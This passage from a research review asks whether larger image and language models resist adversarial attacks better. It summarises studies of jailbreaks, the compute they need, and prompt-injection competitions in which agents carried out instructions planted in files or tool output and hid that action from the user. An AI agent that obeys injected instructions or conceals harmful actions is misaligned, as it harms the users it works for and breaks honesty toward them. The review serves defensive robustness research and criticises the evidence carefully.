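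The figure of 90.46% for human robust accuracy was calculated rather than measured. The attacks targeted the network, so perturbations designed to fool people might lower their accuracy more. The calculation also assumes that people would make no errors on the images that the network classified correctly. Some of the images were hard even before they were perturbed. People's accuracy was about 25% lower on the perturbed images than on the originals, which implies that they misclassified at least a tenth of the originals.

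The human estimate closely matches the predicted ceiling, which is suggestive but could be partly a coincidence. An alternative formula in the same paper has a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 87%. The human estimate also comes from only three people, all of whom work on the problem. The evidence for a ceiling below 100% is stronger than the evidence for its exact value.

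Invalid images may also interfere with training. In one example, the ten-step attack used during training changed an image of a horse into one that could show either a horse or a dog. Adversarial training would still label it a horse. A larger network might learn such labels without becoming more robust in any useful sense.

### Large networks without adversarial training

Most large image models are trained in the ordinary way. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 of them, with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and 1.2 million to 22 billion training images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassified after the images were altered. The average rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters and by 3.2 points for each tenfold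 increase in training images.

Larger models usually train on more data, and in this study the correlation between model size and amount of training data was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues included both in one fit, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 12.5-point drop in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in data with a drop of only 0.5 points. This fit doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in architecture, training method and data quality. For example, DINOv2 models, which learned from 142 million carefully selected images, were more robust than several models trained on far more. The DINOv2 models provide better evidence for an effect of size, because they all used the same dataset and the larger ones were more robust. The largest had the lowest attack success rate of any model in the study, 10.3%.

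However, these attacks are very different from adversarial perturbations of limited size. Zimmerli and colleagues changed colours at random, laid geometric patterns over images, inserted objects, and used standard sets of corrupted and artistic images. They did not limit the size of the change or use a model's gradients to find the most harmful one, so their result can't be combined with accuracies at radius 8/255. They call for tests with gradient-based attacks.

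Their human study also differs from the one on CIFAR-10 because the changes left the images recognisable to people. Six people classified images under the most severe type of geometric pattern and scored above 93% at every strength. At the greatest strength, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognised, so these errors came from the models.

Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, attacked several families of ordinarily trained networks, including ResNets with 20 to 56 layers on CIFAR-10 and 18 to 101 layers on ImageNet. The attacks were limited in size and included PGD and AutoAttack at l-infinity radii from 1/255 to 8/255. To compare models with different clean accuracies, they divided each model's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy.

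Larger networks tended to be more robust than smaller ones in the same family, but the difference was sometimes marginal and some families did not follow the trend. Across families, size and robustness had little correlation. In the AutoAttack results, an answer counts as correct if the true label is among the network's five most likely ones, which is more lenient than the usual measure. Von Berg and colleagues also used ordinary training when they found that wider networks usually had more distant decision boundaries.

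In both cases, a gain in robustness from size doesn't mean that ordinary training produces a robust network. No change of size in these experiments had nearly as large an effect as adversarial training had on Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNet-34.

### Effective dimensionality

Khachaturov and Mullins argue that parameter count is the wrong measure of complexity. They prefer effective dimensionality, which estimates how many directions in the space of parameters the data have pinned down. It is

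N_eff = Σ λ_i / (λ_i + z)

where each λ_i measures how sharply the loss curves along one direction and z is a positive constant. (These λ's have nothing to do with the weight on stability in adversarial training.) A direction with λ_i much larger than z counts as about 1, and a nearly flat one counts as about 0. With z = 1, three directions with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 give an effective dimensionality of 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.01 = 1.5, although there are three parameters.

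Networks with lower effective dimensionality were generally more robust. In most families, larger networks had lower effective dimensionality, so a network with more parameters could be less complex by this measure. ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were exceptions.

Adversarial training also lowered effective dimensionality. For a ResNet-18 and two WideResNets, adversarial training that perturbed the weights as well as the images reduced it by 19% to 24% on average, and by 29% to 31% with extra data. After removing outliers, Khachaturov and Mullins found that a drop of 10 in effective dimensionality was associated with a rise of about 5.5 percentage points in relative accuracy under attack.

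These are correlations, as they acknowledge. Like the Lipschitz constant, the measure can change when a network's output scores are rescaled, even though robust error stays the same, which makes it a weaker explanation of robustness. It may be useful for comparing similar networks, but it doesn't establish that a simpler function makes them robust.

### More robustness without more parameters

In *GRAPE*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) improved a network's robustness without making the final network larger, by changing how it gains capacity during adversarial training. This suggests that capacity is not the main obstacle to robustness. They start with a ResNet-18 whose blocks have inner layers a quarter of the usual width, and at regular intervals they widen one block by about 15%. They choose the block whose output varies along the most directions relative to its inner width, and they start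 the new connections at zero so that the network's output does not change abruptly.

They combined this growth with stabilization, a term added to the training loss that makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. All results are for CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with l-infinity radius 8/255.

| Training | Relative parameter count | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
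| Standard adversarial training | 1.00 | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Guided growth only | 0.75 | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Stabilization only | 1.00 | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Stabilization and growth in a fixed order | 1.00 | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| Stabilization and guided growth (GRAPE) | 0.79 | 82.43% | 56.94% |

GRAPE improved robust accuracy by 5.2 points with 21% fewer parameters and almost the same computation per image, but stabilization at full size accounts for 4.4 of those points. Ye and colleagues also grew a network in a fixed order, ending with an ordinary ResNet-18, and cite the result as evidence that the path to the final architecture matters. That network gained only 0.47 points over stabilization alone. Repeated runs and a stronger attack are needed to confirm differences this small.

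The leading CIFAR-10 result allows a similar comparison at a much larger size. Amini and colleagues added their thresholding operation to a CIFAR-10 network with the same clean and robust accuracy as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. Thresholding raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points, matching the most robust model in Bunzel's compilation. By the scaling formula, the same gain from size alone would take about six times as many parameters.

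## Are larger language models harder to attack?

Text has no natural equivalent of a small radius, because it consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) and changing a single one can reverse a sentence's meaning. Researchers therefore usually let the attacker add text but limit the effort, for example by capping the number of added tokens, the number of attempts or the computation spent searching.

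Two common attacks are jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a request it should refuse, and prompt injections, which place instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page. As in the tests of large image models, attack success rates usually leave out the inputs a model got wrong before the attack, so they can be lower than robust error. A classifier with a clean error of 10% and an attack success rate of 50% has a robust error of 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%.

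As with image models, published language models of different sizes often also differ in how they were trained, including their safety training. Comparing models from a family that shares a training recipe therefore gives better evidence about the effect of size.

### Language models as classifiers

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used two such families. The Pythia models have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and the same pretraining data, and the Qwen2.5 models have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers turned each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer and fine-tuning it on 20,000 examples of one task, such as detecting spam or judging whether a film review is positive. The attacks added a short string of tokens, chosen at random or by search, to the end of the input. On two tasks the added text can't change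 the correct label, and on the others the researchers checked a sample by hand to see whether it had.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, a gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help on two of four tasks, and the differences were smaller.

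In a separate test of whether models refuse harmful requests, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust. These versions had already gone through safety training, so Howe and colleagues suspect the larger ones had learned more from it.

Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation. Each step of a search takes more computation on a larger model because the attacker has to run the model. To compare sizes fairly, Howe and colleagues divided the attack's computation by the computation used to pretrain the model. Larger models usually still took more computation to attack by this measure, though not in every combination of model family, task and attack.

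### Attack compute against defence compute

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attacks to a pool, whether or not they had succeeded, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computation in total, because each round took more. Part of their advantage existed before adversarial training. Large models that started out more robust stayed ahead, but the training didn't widen the gap.

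Larger models trained against attack strings at the end of the text also kept most of their robustness when the string appeared 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attack needs to reach a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the computation for adversarial training doubles the computation the attack needs. Every slope was below 1. If the slope were 0.5, four times as much adversarial training would only double the computation the attack needs. An attacker who increases computation by the same factor as the defender therefore gains an advantage.

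Larger models shifted the curve in the defender's favour. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates from models with at most 12 billion parameters and is illustrated on the spam task, and the slopes were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. The comparison also concerns how each side's compute grows, not which side uses more in total. A defender trains the model once, whereas this attacker needs compute for every input.

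### How much computation a jailbreak takes

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation it takes to jailbreak three safety-trained Qwen2.5 models. They compared a gradient-guided search with a low-computation attack that tries ready-made templates. The table gives the average computation, in trillions of operations, at which half of the attempts had succeeded, and the success rate within ten steps.

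| Parameters | Computation, gradient search | Success, gradient search | Computation, templates | Success, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

The compute used by the gradient search rose 20-fold, but most of that rise occurred because Ehghaghi and colleagues counted the compute for each run in proportion to the model's parameters, and the largest model has about 14 times as many as the smallest. The template attack's compute also includes a separate judge model of fixed size, so its total would rise less even if all three models were equally easy to fool. Judged by success rates, which are a cleaner comparison, size gave some protection against the gradient search and very little against templates. A third attack, in which another language model rewrites the request, still succeeded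 97% of the time against the largest model.

Training made a bigger difference when model size was fixed. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, after each stage of its training. Attack templates succeeded on every request before safety training, on 50% of requests after the first stage, and on 90% after the last.

An attacker can also search for an attack using a small model and reuse it on a large one. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested this with the Qwen3 family. Attacks tailored to single tasks succeeded 61.3% of the time on the 4-billion-parameter model used to develop them, 24.7% on a 32-billion-parameter model and 24.4% on a 235-billion-parameter model. The nearly equal rates on the two larger models suggest that the initial drop may come from switching models as much as from size. Searching directly on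 the larger models might produce more successful attacks.

Scale helps both the attacker and the target when the attacker is a language model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that more capable models were harder to jailbreak and better at jailbreaking others, so an attack's success depended on the capability gap between attacker and target. Four early Llama models were much more robust than expected from their capability.

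### Prompt injection and the training recipe

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models acting as agents, which can use tools, edit code or operate a computer. An attack counted as successful if the model took the harmful action. In most scenarios, the model's final answer also had to conceal that action. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

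Attacks succeeded less often against more capable Claude models, with success rates of 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Anthropic doesn't publish these models' parameter counts, so this is at best indirect evidence about size. Haiku also ran with extended reasoning, while the other two did not.

Across model families, the correlation between attack success and scores on a difficult science test was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability. When they replayed successful attacks on other models, the attacks worked most often against Qwen3 VL, which has 235 billion parameters, succeeding 53% of the time.

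Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a case in *INFUSE* where the larger model was much easier to attack. They gave 19 models long command-line tasks and placed malicious instructions in the files and program output the models would read. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 and 8.4% with the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

GPT-5 often treated the injected instructions as legitimate steps and carried them out along with the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, compared with 63.3% for GPT-5-Nano. A weak agent can escape an attack because it fails before carrying out the injected instructions, so part of the gap in attack success may reflect differences in competence rather than caution. But capable models aren't necessarily vulnerable. The later GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% of its tasks and had an attack success rate of 12.6%.

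Nguyen and colleagues' results also depend on the software around the model. When they replayed successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, only 22% still worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest success rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short.

Other tests within one model family are just as mixed. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found that the injection success rate among accurate Qwen2.5 models rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters and then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion, although the larger model ran with compressed weights.

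| Source | Models, smaller or lower-tier first | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 1.3%, 1.0%, 0.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemma 3, 12 and 27 billion | 18.7%, 13.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 14 and 32 billion | 20.9%, 25.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5-Nano, GPT-5 | 8.4%, 26.3% |
| *Readable Before Actionable* | Qwen2.5, 7 and 14 billion | 47.0%, 42.5% |

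Models that score text instead of writing it show no steady trend with size either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models, which rate answers during the training of other models. Inserted sentences fooled the larger models more often, but the middle-sized model, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the most robust across attacks.

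A good defence may still help larger models more. *IHDec* (2026) measured how often Qwen3 models followed the higher-priority instruction when two conflicted. The rate was 12% to 13% for models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A method that changes how the model chooses its words raised the rate to 29.8% for the smallest model and 38.5% for the largest. As with Howe and colleagues' classifiers, size helped mainly after a defence was added.

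### A theorem about learning from examples in a prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) derives a bound for a simple version of in-context learning and concludes that the largest safe perturbation grows with the square root of capacity.

In this setting, each task has its own list of d weights, β. The prompt contains N examples of inputs x with answers y = β·x + noise, and the model must predict the answer for a new x. The model has a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that language models use to combine information across a text. Capacity here means m, the dimension of each attention head, not the total number of parameters.

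The attacker doesn't edit the prompt. Instead, the attacker changes the distribution from which tasks come, by a Wasserstein distance of at most ρ. This distance measures how far the task weights must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem bounds the worst-case error by

ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + terms of order 1/N

Suppose the shift is allowed to add at most ε to the error. If the term with m dominates, the bound holds the added error to ε for ρ up to ε√m/(C₁√d), which is the square-root law. But the next term doesn't contain m, so the bound can't guarantee safety beyond ρ = √(ε√N/C₂), however large m becomes. The square-root law therefore can't continue indefinitely.

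A more serious problem is that the written proof introduces the factor √(d/m) as a scaling assumption. The paper's lemma on how strongly predictions respond to β contains no m. Zhang and colleagues checked their derivations with the proof assistant Lean, but such a check only shows that the conclusions follow from the premises, not that the premises are true.

Another lemma in the paper suggests the opposite. In that lemma, the fully trained model makes the same predictions as ridge regression, with a penalty that depends only on the noise and the spread of the training tasks. Two models with different m would then give identical answers to every prompt, and so be equally robust. With many examples in the prompt, the shift would also barely affect either model, because the examples reveal the new task. For d = 20, N = 100 and the paper's penalty of 0.1, moving the average task by a distance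 of 1 adds only about two millionths to the squared error.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 pretrained models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They mislabelled some of the examples in the prompt and defined the safe radius as the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. They acknowledge that the safe radius is only a proxy for the shift in the theorem. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 on labelling text as safe or unsafe.

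| Parameters | Head dimension | Safe radius, 4 examples | Safe radius, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 64 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 billion | 128 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Doubling the head dimension should multiply the radius by 1.41, but the radius grew by factors of only 1.08 and 1.16 between the first two models. With four examples, it grew most between two models with the same head dimension. Zhang and colleagues attribute that increase to extra layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. They report that a power law in total parameters fits the first three models almost perfectly (R² = 0.999), but refitting it to the four-example values in the table gives an R² of about 0.77. Their fit also excludes the 7-billion-parameter model.

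The trend reversed in other families too. Pythia's safe radius fell from 0.31 at 1.4 billion parameters to 0.22 at 6.9 billion. Across all 21 models, the safe radius correlated with accuracy on correctly labelled prompts at 0.90, so it may mostly measure how well a model does the task.

A radius above 0.5 is also outside the stated test range and hard to interpret as robust learning. It means that the model gives the right answer when most of its examples are wrong, presumably because it had already learned what "safe" means. These experiments support the idea that models need some competence to be robust, but not the square-root law.

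### Does longer reasoning help?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Letting it write more steps increases its complexity, measured by running time, without adding parameters. The increases in these experiments are modest compared with the exponential running time that Nakkiran's second construction requires.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini become harder to attack when they reason for longer. They did no adversarial training against the attacks. In one set of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker could write almost anything. The attack success rate often fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

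That result applies to attackers working under limits. Zaremba and colleagues capped the length of the added text, the number of attempts (25 in one case) or the number of optimization steps, depending on the attack. A more persistent attacker might still succeed. One attack changed the numerical vectors that represent tokens, within a norm limit, the closest equivalent here to a radius. They also devised an attack meant to make the model think less.

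Longer reasoning helped much less when the rule was ambiguous, because extra time doesn't settle what the rule means. For requests that might or might not count as misuse, attackers often found a wording that didn't clearly break the policy.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, forcing each to reason for a set length, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter QwQ went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%, and from keeping a secret in its prompt about 60% of the time to about 80%. The prompts told the models to resist such attacks, and longer reasoning gave them more chance to apply that instruction. Refusal of harmful requests hardly changed.

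The benefit of longer reasoning reversed if the attacker could read the reasoning. For this case, Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained the forbidden material, whatever the final answer. By this measure, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew. If each token has an independent chance p of revealing something forbidden, the chance of at least one failure in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^L. With p = 0.0001, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Leaking a secret in the reasoning is a real failure, but repeating an injected instruction may be harmless if the model never acts on it. Wu and colleagues warn that hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution, because some models can use tools while they reason.

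Images are a harder test because the attacker can use gradients within an ordinary perturbation radius. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, note that longer reasoning had cut the success rate of image attacks on a version of o1 only from 46% to 39%. They suspected that reasoning can't correct for an attack that has already corrupted the model's perception of the image.

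To test this, they compared three related vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training. Each model had to name a property of a pictured object, such as its shape. Repeating a reminder of the correct answer in the prompt increased the amount of computation. The table gives the average number of PGD steps needed to force a wrong answer at an l-infinity radius of 64/255.

| Adversarial training | No reminder | One reminder | Five reminders |
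|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

Extra computation helped most where the model was already robust. The lightly trained model also benefited at the smaller radius of 16/255, where the number of steps rose from 18.8 to 27.2. The larger radius is eight times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and some successful attacks on the most robust model visibly turned a ball into a cube.

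Model size did not substitute for adversarial training. McDonald and colleagues asked two large models without this training to reason step by step about images that an attacker had perturbed using other models. Accuracy rose from 27.0% to 27.5% for a 90-billion-parameter Llama model and from 13.0% to 18.0% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but neither gain met their threshold for statistical significance. A 20-billion-parameter reasoning model also gained little from thousands of extra tokens until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images.
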